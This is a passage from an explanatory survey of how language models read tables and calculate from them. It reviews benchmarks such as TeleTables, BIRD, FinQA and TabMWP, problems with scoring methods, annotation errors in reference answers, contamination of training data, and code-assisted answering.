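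The difference was largest for hierarchical tables in HTML, where GPT-4o found 81.1% of cells by description but only 1.5% by number. In a table with merged cells, it isn't obvious what counts as the third row, so part of this failure may again come from different ways of numbering. On simple tables, the models did worse as the tables grew, and they missed cells in the middle more often than cells in the first and last rows. *MMTU* (2025), a large collection of table tasks, has a similar test on tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, and leading models of that year still missed many cells.

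*TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 629 tables, both as text and as clean images. With images, both models correctly named a column from its number about 95% of the time, but correctly reproduced a row from its number at most 5.1% of the time. Both did clearly better with text on questions about table structure overall. Across all the tested models, however, reproducing a row from its number and giving the position of a cell were among the hardest tasks, whether the tables were text or images.

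The prompt's instructions were probably a major cause of such results. They told the models to count from zero, starting at the top-left cell. When the researchers removed this rule, GPT-5.2's accuracy at reading a numbered cell in an image rose by 53 points, from about 19%. Less information shouldn't make a model better at reading, so the model's row numbering had most likely differed from the answer key's. But removing the rule made little difference when the model had to reproduce a whole row, so that failure remains unexplained.

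Models do better when a picture shows row numbers and column letters. Spreadsheet programs print these along the edges, so a model can often read a cell's address instead of counting rows and columns. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on screenshots and photographs from the web, with questions such as "What is the value in cell G11?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 71.4% of these questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 65.3%. These percentages are consistent with only 49 questions, however, which gives each a margin of error of about 13 points. Accuracy also fell for cells further down or further to the right.

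Models find numbered columns more easily than numbered rows, but Ma and colleagues found that small models usually found the right row but not the right column. *ViTaB-A* (2026), which asked models to cite the cells behind an answer, also reports row accuracy 1.3 to 2 times as high as column accuracy for Markdown tables and images. The likely reason is that these questions identify a row by its contents. A model that recognizes "South" has found the whole row, since the rest of it follows directly in the text. To find row 37 without such a clue, it has to count lines and determine whether to include the header. When Ma and colleagues wrote a table column by column, with each header beside its values, the models found the right column but not the right row.

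No one appears to have published results on how well the leading models of late 2026 look up cells by position. For this task, Ma and colleagues recommend a database query or a short program, which will count the rows correctly every time.

### Reading the table or remembering it

A model can sometimes answer a question about a table without reading the table, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that it can read one. The tables in ToTTo come from Wikipedia, which is part of most models' training data, so Pang and colleagues tested models on 500 basic questions with the tables removed. Llama 2 70B scored 55.4% on the ToTTo questions and GPT-3.5 scored 56.8%, a little above guessing. Both scored close to 50% on HiTab. Memory therefore helped these two models very little, but the researchers didn't report the same test for GPT-4-turbo, the model most likely to remember the facts.

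Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, made this comparison the center of their benchmark. It has 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in the technical standards for mobile networks. In one condition, a model gets only the name of the table and of the document, and in the other it gets the table too. The researchers ran each of 20 open models 16 times per question and counted the most frequent answer. These are some of the results:

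| Model | From memory | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on these standards | 58.0% | 65.0% |

The two larger models' scores with the table clearly come from reading it. The small model with special training scored 65.0% with the tables and 58.0% without them, so the first score alone would misleadingly suggest a moderate ability to read tables.

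These questions also have more options than those in TabIS. The printed examples have five, and if all the questions do, random guessing would be right only 20% of the time. Qwen3 32B was right in 91.2% of single attempts, and correcting for guessing would lower this only to 89%.

The model's accuracy in single attempts depended strongly on the question. It got 94.7% of direct lookups right but only 62.5% of questions that combined several criteria. It made no mistakes on small tables and scored 88.0% on large ones. The lookup score is high partly because the researchers kept a basic question only if another model, given the table, had answered it correctly in at least three of four attempts. This would have removed many questions that are hard for models in general.

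Researchers can also keep models from relying on memory by using tables that didn't exist when the models were trained. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) collected Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025 and had six open models write facts about them. For comparison, the models did the same with tables from an older benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. If the models had been relying on memory, they should have made more mistakes on the new tables.

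Most of the models had lower TAPEX-Acc scores, which are based on the TAPEX classifier, on new tables than on old ones. But human annotators, who marked errors in the output of four of the models, found fewer errors on new tables with the same mix of subjects. Memorisation could still have helped the models on the old tables, because they wrote simpler sentences about the new ones, typically like "France is in qualifying group D", and wrote more often about counts and extremes for the old ones. The choice of subjects had a clearer effect. In this comparison, 73 of the 100 new tables were about sport, to match the older benchmark. The models made more errors on a second set of new tables, which had equal shares of sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

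Some errors came from misunderstanding what the table covered. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival. The cells it used were correct, but they didn't support this conclusion because the table listed only the awards for *Bird*.

The study also casts doubt on the automatic score. TAPEX's correlation with the human annotations was only 0.11, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported 0.80. Their figure seems to come from just eight systems, which ranged from poor to good. A classifier may tell such systems apart but be of little use for comparing newer models that rarely make obvious mistakes. A language model used as a judge did better in the later study, with a correlation of 0.53.

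### Finding the right table first

All these tests give the model the right table or at least name it. With a large collection, the system has to find the table itself, and a table on the right subject may not contain the answer. *TableSeek* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "What is the capital of Australia?" One table mentions Australia and has a column headed "Capital Region", but it doesn't name the capital. Another lists the answer, Canberra, under "Seat of Government", but shares fewer words with the question.

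*Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) introduced TCR-Bench, a test with 209 questions and 637 tables, many of which closely resemble the table needed to answer a question. Some differ from it in columns such as "total_add_10", which contains the original values plus ten. A common search method compares a numerical representation of the question's meaning with one of each table's meaning. Its first choice came from the right group of similar tables for about 68% of the questions, but it was the right table for only 17.2%.

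TableSeek has a language model search more like a person would. The model writes a set of search terms *P*, and a program gives each table *T* the score

(number of terms in *P* that occur in *T*) / (number of terms in *P*).

The model then reads the headers and some matching rows of the best tables. If the collection uses "Seat of Government" for capitals, the model can search again with those words. It then chooses a table and tries to answer, moving on to the next table if the evidence is missing.

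With Qwen3 30B and up to ten steps, TableSeek tried the right table at some point for 50.7% of the questions. The best conventional method, in which a second model reorders the first five search results, put the right table first for 42.1%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because TableSeek can try several tables. The table it used for its final answer was the right one for 43.1% of the questions, about the same as the conventional method. TableSeek's answers still matched the reference answers somewhat better, with an F1 score of 0.361 compared with 0.317 for the conventional method.

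Tian and colleagues also gave the model only the matching rows instead of whole tables, both during the search and for the final answer. The system still tried the right table for 44.5% of the questions, but the F1 score fell to 0.080. The model had the right rows, but without the headers and the rest of the table it usually couldn't interpret the numbers.

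## What counts as a correct answer

Every score depends on a rule for comparing a model's answer with the reference answer. All the common rules score some answers incorrectly, even on a question as simple as "By what percentage did total revenue grow from 2024 to 2025?" Total revenue rose from 200 to 222, so the reference answer is 11%.

| Scoring method | Correct response it can reject | Faulty response it can accept |
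|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "0.11" | "11%", from dividing South's change of 8 by 72 |
| Numerical tolerance of 5% | "0.11" | "11.5%" |
| Multiple choice | None, if the model names an option | A lucky guess |
| Text overlap | "It rose 11%" | "Total revenue grew by 10%" |
| Comparing the output of code | A program that returns 200, 222 and 11% | A program that reads the last row instead of the row labeled "Total" |
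| LLM judge | "0.11", if the judge doesn't convert it | "About 10%", if the judge is lenient |

### Matching, tolerance and options

Even exact match can accept an answer reached by mistake. A model that reads South's row instead of the total and divides by the wrong year's figure gets 8 / 72 = 11.1%, which rounds to the reference answer.

Many researchers relax the exact-match rule to accept answers that differ only in form. *Reasoning by Commented Code for Table Question Answering* (Pyo, Seok and Lee, 2026) scored seven models on WikiTableQuestions, a benchmark about Wikipedia tables, using both exact match and a looser "fuzzy" match. Fuzzy match raised the scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points, almost as much as the 5.2-point difference between the best and worst models.

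A numerical tolerance accepts any number close enough to the reference. If the reference is 11%, a relative tolerance of 1% accepts anything from 10.89% to 11.11%, and a tolerance of 5% accepts 10.45% to 11.55%. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, reports a strict score at 1% and a looser one at 5%. Both tolerances would reject 9.9%, the result of dividing by 222 instead of 200, but a tolerance of 10% would just accept it.

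The right tolerance also depends on the kind of number. If the answer is the year 2025, a tolerance of 1% accepts every year from 2005 to 2045. The same tolerance can also hide calculation errors. One item in WikiTableQuestions asks for the average attendance at six GameStorm gaming conventions. Pyo and colleagues report that a Table-R1 model correctly added the figures to get 5,532 but gave the average as 918.67 instead of 922, a 0.4% error that a 1% tolerance would accept.

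Multiple choice avoids the problem of comparing answers, but Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, object that it puts the correct answer in the prompt. Suppose the options are 7.5%, 10%, 11% and 22%. A model that can't work out the growth rate can still test each option and find that 200 × 1.11 is 222. The wrong options matter too. A model that calculated 9.9% would pick 10%, but if that option were missing, it would probably pick 11% as the nearest and be marked correct.

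The wrong answer again gets the higher score for text overlap. If the reference is "Total revenue grew by 11%", the wrong sentence in the table has a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 and the right one has a score of 0.25.

### Comparing the output of programs

In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Researchers usually run the model's query on a test database and count it as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. A wrong query can pass this test by chance, just as a program that always reads the last row of a table can happen to find the right figure.

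In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases among the queries that ten systems had written for 1,533 questions in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. For each query that had passed, their software searched for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the query and the reference gave different results. Counting all the queries with such differences as wrong lowered the systems' accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points.

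But most of these queries were probably not wrong. The researchers examined 50 of the differences for one system and blamed its query in 26% of them. The question was ambiguous in another 10%, and the reference query was faulty in the rest. At that rate, about 3.5 of the 13.5 points this system lost in the strictest version of the test would reflect its own errors.

Comparing outputs can also be far too strict. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) examined queries whose results can vary because they use AI models to process the data. The usual comparison accepted only 36% of the valid queries on one database system and 25% on another. Yet it wrongly accepted a query that lacked a command to remove duplicates, because the test data had no duplicates.

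### An experiment on scoring methods

To measure how often a scoring method makes mistakes, a researcher needs to know in advance which answers are right. Wolff and Hulsebos produced 350 such answers from lookup questions in TQA-Bench, a benchmark about sets of related tables. For example, one question asks for the description of an air carrier with a given number.

To produce 175 right answers, the researchers gave a language model each question and the single row that contained the answer. To produce 175 wrong answers, they first replaced the correct value with a different one chosen at random from the same column, so the model wrote a plausible sentence around a false value. People then checked the answers and found that about 94% of those meant to be right were right, and 98% of those meant to be wrong were wrong.

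The researchers first tried two automatic scores. SacreBLEU is a standardized version of BLEU, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning. With both, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. The table shows two examples of this problem from another dataset. The models replied in full sentences, but the table gives only the main point of each reply.

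| Question | Reference | Reply | SacreBLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city's population in 2016 | 1,375 | 1,375 (right) | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| A city's population in 2016 | 1,375 | 45,000 (wrong) | 0.0 | 0.81 |
| How long a football team has existed | since 1908 | Since 1908 (right) | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| How long a football team has existed | since 1908 | Since 1974 (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.82 |

Any SacreBLEU cutoff low enough to accept the right answer about the football team also accepts the wrong one. The references are a word or two long and the replies are several lines long, so the number that makes a reply right or wrong is a tiny part of the text used to compute the scores.

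Wolff and Hulsebos then used the open model Qwen2.5 32B as a judge. They gave it the question, the reply and the reference value, and used it to check whether the reply matched the reference. It accepted 95.8% of the right answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones. The 0.8% comes from only one or two mistakes, so the true rate could be as high as 3% or 4%.

These error rates show how the judge would distort a model's score. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, the judge will on average report

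0.958*a* + 0.008(1 − *a*).

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 76.8%, and a perfect model would score 95.8%. The judge is therefore much better than the text scores, but it underrates good models by a few points.

When the researchers used this judge on open answers, models did clearly worse on TQA-Bench than in earlier multiple-choice tests. This supports their objection to multiple choice, but they had also changed some questions and made the tables smaller. Their prompt may also have affected the results, since it still included the instruction to "evaluate each option" but listed no options.

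The experiment tests the judge only on easy cases. All 350 answers were lookups. With a long calculation, the judge may have to pick out the final answer from a dozen intermediate figures. A random value from the same column is also usually far from the right one. Real errors can be much closer, such as 918.67 instead of 922, and the experiment doesn't show how often the judge would accept those.

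A smaller check suggests that other judges can be less accurate. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts with human verdicts on 57 answers. The model wrongly rejected eight and wrongly accepted one, an error rate of 16%. Like Qwen2.5, it erred mostly by rejecting correct answers, but it made errors far more often.

### Answers that are tables

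Some questions call for a whole table as the answer, such as one listing the growth rate of each region. A model might put the regions in columns instead of rows and write 0.25 instead of 25%. Exact match would count this table as wrong even though every figure is correct.

*TABXEVAL* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) compares two such tables by first pairing up their rows, columns and cells. It matches identical text where possible and uses a language model to handle abbreviations, synonyms and changes of layout. It then counts what is missing, extra or only partly correct, and measures how far apart the numbers are. It produces a weighted score and a list of the errors. Users can choose the weights, for example to penalize a missing row more than a missing cell.

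The researchers tested TabXEval on 50 tables, each with five altered versions that people had ranked by quality. With GPT-4o, TabXEval's rankings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the human rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The next best method reached 0.30 and exact match 0.18. TabXEval's advantage depended on the language model, and with a Gemini model its correlation was only 0.30. It also needs a reference table, costs more to run than simple measures, and has difficulty with hierarchical tables.

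### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong result if the reference answer has an annotation error, meaning that it is wrong or ambiguous. Pyo and colleagues noticed that two very different systems sometimes gave the same answer to a question in WikiTableQuestions, but that answer differed from the reference. For one question about how many away games a football team won, the reference is 7, the total number of wins, but only 2 were away. For another, about the total attendance at ten games, the reference is 76,000 instead of 76,500.

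The researchers corrected the clearest errors in the test set and scored the systems again. Every score rose by 0.9 to 1.2 points, and the ranking stayed the same. At least 1% of the references must therefore have been wrong. Checking cases where two systems agree with each other but not with the reference finds errors that lowered those systems' scores, but it misses errors where a system made the same mistake as the annotator.

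Annotators often misread tables in the same ways models do. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a long-document benchmark, lists 106 corrections. Some of the old reference answers came from the row next to the correct one. For others, annotators had applied a percentage of internet users to everyone in a survey, or counted a cell that ran over two lines as two entries.

The problem is much worse in text-to-SQL. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search for errors and SQL experts check what it found. They found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from a selection of BIRD's questions, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder benchmark. In both, the most common cause was annotators misunderstanding the data. For example, one reference query in BIRD sorted lap times as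 text instead of numbers. In Spider 2.0-Snow, four queries failed to remove duplicate rows that an earlier step had created.

These rates include ambiguous questions and queries that return the right result by luck, so they don't mean that more than half of all verdicts were wrong. If more than half were wrong, no accurate system could score above 50%, but the best systems in Klopfenstein and colleagues' study scored about 70% on BIRD.

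Jin and colleagues also measured the effect on rankings. They drew 100 BIRD questions at random, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. The scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and some systems moved nine places:

| System | Rank on the original questions | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
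| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, largely because some of its correct queries had been marked wrong. For 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed its result from wrong to right, and in 11 of these its original query already matched the corrected one. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%. It lost two of those four points because its queries did not remove duplicates, a mistake the annotators had also made.

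The small sample is unlikely to be the main reason the rankings changed. With only 100 questions, a few answers can move a system several places, but the rank correlation between systems' results on the original 100 questions and on BIRD's full development set was 0.85, compared with only 0.32 between the original and corrected 100. Some of the change may come from clearer wording, since the researchers also rewrote 19 of the questions.

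### Scores near the ceiling

Annotation errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer. These questions can explain at most a tenth of the 400 failures of a model that scores 60%, but all 40 failures of a model that scores 96%.

They can also reverse the order of two strong models. In this invented example, model B is two points ahead:

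| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 960 sound questions | 955 | 945 |
| Matches the wrong reference on the other 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Published score | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Gives the true answer, out of 1,000 | 995 | 955 |

Model A gives the true answer to all 40 faulty questions and gets no points for them. Model B makes the same mistake as the annotators on 30 of them and gives the true answer to the other 10. Model B scores higher, even though it makes 45 errors in all and model A makes 5.

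TabFact is a dataset of true and false statements about Wikipedia tables. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 200 of its statements, removed 27 as badly written or ambiguous, and changed the label of three more. These flaws had caused about 75% of the tested models' apparent errors.

On the remaining 173 statements, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini made no errors, while the weakest model made 17. A perfect result on so few items is compatible with a true error rate of about 2%. The cleaned set may also contain undetected faults, because the researchers examined only statements where at least one model disagreed with the label.

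### Tables the model has already seen

A correct reference answer is of little use if it was in the model's training data. This contamination is a particular risk with public tables, because companies train models on text from the web.

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the test tables. Gorla and Puduppully (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* for Tabula-8B, a model that predicts one column of a table from the others. They found that some of the test sets on which it did best appeared in full in its training data. Removing exact duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the same records can appear elsewhere under different column names. A model can also learn the answers from other tables, such as which weekday a date falls on.

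Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers have to test the model itself. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of multiple-choice question about eight well-known datasets. Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In one kind, the model saw a row with some values hidden and had to choose the right values. In the other, it had to pick the one real row.

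The researchers asked the same questions about altered versions of each dataset. In one version, they drew the values in each column independently, so the rows no longer described real cases. In another, they replaced names and categories with codes. A model that does well only on the real data has probably seen it before.

Four of the eight datasets, including the list of passengers on the *Titanic*, showed signs of contamination. An older test, in which a model has to reproduce rows word for word, had detected nothing in one of the four. The new test is more sensitive, but it counts any result significantly better than chance as contamination. That is a low threshold, since a model that had never seen the passenger list could still guess that first-class tickets cost more than third-class ones.

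Silvestri and colleagues stress that the test can't prove a dataset is uncontaminated. They found no sign of contamination in a mushroom dataset that has been public for decades. They also didn't measure how much contamination raises scores. Gorla and Puduppully cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 6 points less accurate when familiar datasets had been altered, but the models in that study were predicting values rather than answering questions.

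Benchmark designers have several partial defenses against memorization. For example, *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of table reasoning, presents each example in 35 prompt formats, so a model that has memorized only one of them gets about 3% of the credit. This doesn't help if the model has memorized the facts in the table, because it can reproduce those in any format.

A held-out test set, whose questions are kept secret, prevents developers from training on the answers, at least until the questions leak. Anyone who tests a company's model over the internet sends the company a copy of the questions. If the tables come from Wikipedia, they may be in the model's training data even if the questions are not.

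Newly made tables solve this problem only until someone publishes them and they end up in training data. A new table can also contain old facts, such as a list of past champions. Invented figures like those in the revenue table avoid this, but if a program generates thousands of such tables from a few templates, a model can learn the templates instead.

Withholding reference queries also makes annotation errors harder to find. Only 121 of the 547 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow had published reference queries, so Jin and colleagues could not check the other 426.

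## Calculating from tables

Even when the reference answer is correct, a score only shows whether the final number was right. To calculate that number, a model has to choose the cells, choose the operation and carry it out, and it can fail at any of these steps. Suppose the question is again by what percentage total revenue grew from 2024 to 2025. The right answer is (222 − 200) / 200 = 11%, and these are some ways to miss it:

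| Step | Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cells | Using North's row instead of the total | 25% |
| Choosing the operation | Dividing the increase by the 2025 figure | 9.9% |
| Choosing the operation | Averaging the two regional growth rates | 7.5% |
| Carrying it out | Working out 22 / 200 as 0.12 | 12% |

Averaging the regional rates is a tempting mistake because the arithmetic is faultless. North grew by 25%, South shrank by 10%, and the average of 25 and −10 is 7.5. But a simple average treats the regions as equally large, although North had 60% of the revenue in 2024 and South had 40%. Weighting the rates by these shares gives the correct figure:

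0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × (−10%) = 15% − 4% = 11%.

The 7.5% correctly answers a different question, which is how much the regions grew on average. Using a calculator doesn't help determine which of the two questions someone is asking.

### Benchmarks from financial reports

Some benchmarks record the cells and the operation behind each answer, which helps researchers find the step that went wrong. For one of them, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, hired eleven finance professionals to write 8,281 questions about pages from the earnings reports of large US companies. The writers marked the table rows and sentences needed for each answer and wrote the calculation as a short program, using ten operations such as adding, dividing and averaging a row. For the growth in total revenue, the program would be:

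```
subtract(222, 200), divide(#0, 200)
```

The "#0" stands for the result of the subtraction. Most of the programs are similarly short. About 59% have one operation, and only 8% have three or more. The researchers also left out tables with more than 20 rows or complex nested headers.

One of the harder questions is how the number of vested shares at Garmin changed from 2005 to 2006. The text gives the total value of the vested shares as $8,249 in 2005 and $9,413 in 2006, and the table gives the average value per option as $9.48 and $20.01. The program divides each year's total by that year's average and subtracts the 2005 result from the 2006 result, which gives 470 − 870 = −400. An accountant might dispute this method because the averages are for options granted in those two years, while shares that vest in a given year usually come from earlier grants.

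*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei et al., 2021) contains 16,552 questions that finance students wrote about 2,757 tables and the paragraphs around them. About 42% of the questions require arithmetic, and a numerical answer must have the right scale, such as thousands or millions. One question is what share of Microsoft's revenue came from its commercial cloud business in 2019. The text gives the cloud revenue as $38.1 billion, while the table, which is in millions, gives the total as 125,843. The correct share is 38,100 / 125,843 = 30.28%, but a model that ignores the units and divides 38.1 by 125,843 gets 0.03%.

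The documents in Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MULTIHIERTT*, have almost four tables each on average, most of them hierarchical. The 10,440 questions include 2,119 from FinQA. In one example, the reader must find out how much sales rose in 2018 in the business segment that had received the most funds in 2017. One table shows that this was Aerospace Systems, with 9,560 million dollars. Another has separate rows for its products and services, which give

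(11,087 − 10,064) + (2,009 − 2,067) = 965.

Every segment in that table has a "Product" row, so a model that searches only for "Product" and "2018" may pick a figure from the wrong segment.

### Word problems and mixed questions

*Dynamic Prompt Learning via Policy Gradient for Semi-structured Mathematical Reasoning* (Lu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents TabMWP, a collection of 38,431 school mathematics problems. Choosing the cells is much easier in these problems because their tables have only 13 cells on average. In one problem, someone buys 5 kilograms of beads at $3.42 per kilogram, 4 kilograms at $1.95 and 3 kilograms at $2.18, for a total of $31.44. The tables are still necessary, since GPT-3 got only 7% of the problems right when the researchers removed them and gave no answer options.

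These were the best results in the original studies:

| Benchmark | Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA (2021) | F1 | 58.0% | 90.8% |
| FinQA (2021) | Accuracy | 61.2% | 91.2% |
| MultiHiertt (2022) | F1 | 38.4% | 87.0% |
| TabMWP (2022) | Accuracy | 68.2% | 90.2% |

The people tested on the first three benchmarks were finance professionals or similar experts. On FinQA, ordinary online workers scored 50.7%, below the best model. The F1 scores give partial credit for answers with several parts.

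The questions in TableBench vary more. Its 18 categories include counting, ranking and calculations with dates, as well as correlation, forecasting and the search for anomalies. Wu and colleagues estimate that an answer takes 6.3 steps on average. One of their examples asks how much an airline's operating expenses rose in 2018, but the table doesn't list operating expenses. It gives the cost of fuel ($9,307 in 2018 and $6,913 in 2017) and fuel's share of operating expenses (24% and 20%). The model has to realize that it can divide one by the other:

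9,307 / 0.24 − 6,913 / 0.20 ≈ 4,214.

This result is less precise than it looks because the table rounds the shares to whole percentages. The actual shares could be anywhere from 23.5% to 24.5% and from 19.5% to 20.5%, so the true increase could be as low as 2,500 or as high as 5,900. A model that answered "roughly 4,000, but the table is too imprecise to be sure" would give the better answer but could still lose points.

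People scored 87.1 out of 100 on TableBench's numerical questions and 82.1 on data analysis. All the models tested in 2024 did worse overall. Later scores aren't always comparable because some researchers use only part of the benchmark. *MATA* (2026), for instance, leaves out four categories whose answers aren't short, including causal analysis and charts. Newer benchmarks have longer calculations. The 238 hardest problems in *FinanceReasoning* (2025) have about ten operators each.

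### Where the mistakes happen

Researchers can measure how many errors a step causes by doing that step for the model. When Chen and colleagues gave their best FinQA system the correct rows and sentences, its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 70.0%. Finding the wrong evidence therefore explained less than a quarter of its errors, although the system still had to pick the right numbers from those rows.

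When a question involves several hierarchical tables, finding the right numbers is a bigger problem than choosing the right operation. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 errors that their best system made on the MultiHiertt benchmark. The system used a wrong number or piece of text in 43 cases, left out a number in 21, and chose the wrong operation in 19.

Srivastava, Malik and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering*, sorted the errors of large language models in a similar way:

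| Benchmark | Wrong or missing numbers | Wrong approach | Wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA | 44.8% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| FinQA | 35.4% | 40.6% | 24.1% |
| MultiHiertt | 52.0% | 27.5% | 20.5% |

"Wrong approach" means the model misunderstood the question or lacked financial knowledge, such as the formula for return on investment. "Wrong calculation" includes putting the right numbers in the wrong places in a formula, so the last column overstates the share of errors caused by arithmetic alone. The TAT-QA percentages are rough, since they are consistent with only 58 errors. Still, on all three benchmarks, at least 70% of the errors came from choosing the wrong numbers or approach.

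A model can reach the correct answer using the wrong operation. To detect this, Chen and colleagues report program accuracy, which counts a program as correct only if it is mathematically equivalent to the reference program. Their best system had a program accuracy of 58.9% and an answer accuracy of 61.2%.

One example in the paper shows how a faulty calculation can give the right answer. The question asks for the percentage change in the total value of a company's unvested shares. There were 762 shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with an average value of 42 in both years. The reference program multiplies the shares by their value before calculating the change, but the system calculated only the change in the number of shares. The paper presents this as an error, yet both programs give −6.4% because the value per share stayed the same. If it had risen to 45 in 2010, the total value would have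 gone up by 0.3%, and the system would still have answered −6.4%.

### Reading many cells

Even a model that rarely misreads a cell can often make mistakes in calculations that need many cells. If a model reads each cell correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it reads all *n* cells correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. For 50 cells at 99% accuracy, that probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

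| Number of cells | 99% accuracy per cell | 99.9% accuracy per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% |

These two models would score nearly the same on a benchmark whose questions use values from only two or three cells, but someone who asks for the total of a long column would notice the difference immediately.

Errors in reading a table tend to occur together. A model that mistakes one column for another, for example, will misread every value it looks up there. If a model reads each of 50 cells correctly 99% of the time, and the cells are always either all right or all wrong, it will read all 50 correctly 99% of the time. The effect of an error also depends on the operation, since a single misread cell almost always makes a total wrong but usually leaves the maximum unchanged.

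Accuracy falls similarly as calculations get longer. The best early system on MultiHiertt got 43.6% of one-step questions exactly right, 34.7% of two-step questions, and 15.1% of questions with more than three steps. If each step had failed independently at the one-step rate, only 19% of the two-step answers would have been right. Accuracy fell more slowly than this, probably because a failure such as not finding the right table can ruin a short calculation as easily as a long one.

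In *TABLEROUTE*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) tested several models on Wikipedia tables and found that accuracy generally fell as tables grew. It fell fastest for questions that required arithmetic or combining many values.

### What code can and can't fix

Code-assisted answering removes almost all errors in carrying out an operation. It also largely solves the problem of reading many cells, because a program that names the right column reads 50 cells as reliably as two. But the model still has to choose the column and the operation. Suppose it writes this Python code to find the company's growth rate:

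```
growth = table["2025"] / table["2024"] - 1
growth.mean()
```

On the revenue table, this returns 8.7%, the average of 25%, −10% and 11%, because the program treats "Total" as a third region. Removing that row gives 7.5%, which is still wrong. Another faulty program might add up each whole column, including the total, and compare the sums. It would count all the revenue twice in both years, but the growth rate would still be correct, at 444 / 400 − 1 = 11%. A test that checks only the answer would therefore miss the mistake.

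Srivastava and colleagues compared direct answers, written reasoning and code on the same questions. For TAT-QA, they left out questions that only required finding a piece of text. These are the accuracies for the strongest model they tested and one of the smallest:

| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TAT-QA | 55.8% | 86.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4, FinQA | 65.1% | 72.4% | 75.3% |
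| GPT-4, MultiHiertt | 41.4% | 55.1% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, TAT-QA | 10.9% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B, FinQA | 26.1% | 34.2% | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B, MultiHiertt | 14.9% | 22.9% | 14.9% |

Using code instead of written reasoning helps some models and hurts others. Of two models now long out of date, GPT-4 scored 3 to 12 points higher with code, while Mistral scored much lower, presumably because it often couldn't write a working program. TableBench shows the same split among small models. With code, the numerical score of DeepSeek-Coder 7B rose from 6.5 to 34.7, while that of Qwen2 7B fell from 16.1 to 0.8.

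GPT-4's gains from using code roughly match what would be expected from the error analysis. If the shares of calculation errors apply to its written answers, perfect calculation would have added 3.6 points on TAT-QA, 6.6 on FinQA and 9.2 on MultiHiertt. Code added 3.1, 2.9 and 12.1. The researchers' own prompting method, which doesn't run code, did about as well. It instructs the model to recall the relevant financial knowledge, extract the numbers and then calculate in small steps. GPT-4 scored 88.7%, 76.1% and 70.3% with this method.

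Code can make a much bigger difference when there is more data, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the business records in *Era by Eon*. Large tables remain difficult, however. *TableRoute* analyzed 600 errors, 200 each from short tables, long tables, and tables too large for the model to read at once. Across all three groups, the most common cause was matching words in the question to the wrong column or value, which accounted for 42% of the errors.

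For the largest tables, where programs had to produce the answers, mismatches between the question and the table caused 52% of the errors. Another 41% came from faulty programs or from steps that cut the table down to a manageable size. The researchers tested older models and were developing their own method to reduce such mismatches, but the problem doesn't depend on their method. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a question about a basketball dataset asks for the number of rebounds where the ball didn't change possession. A program can add up the right column only if the model interprets "OREB" as offensive rebounds.

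### What written reasoning costs

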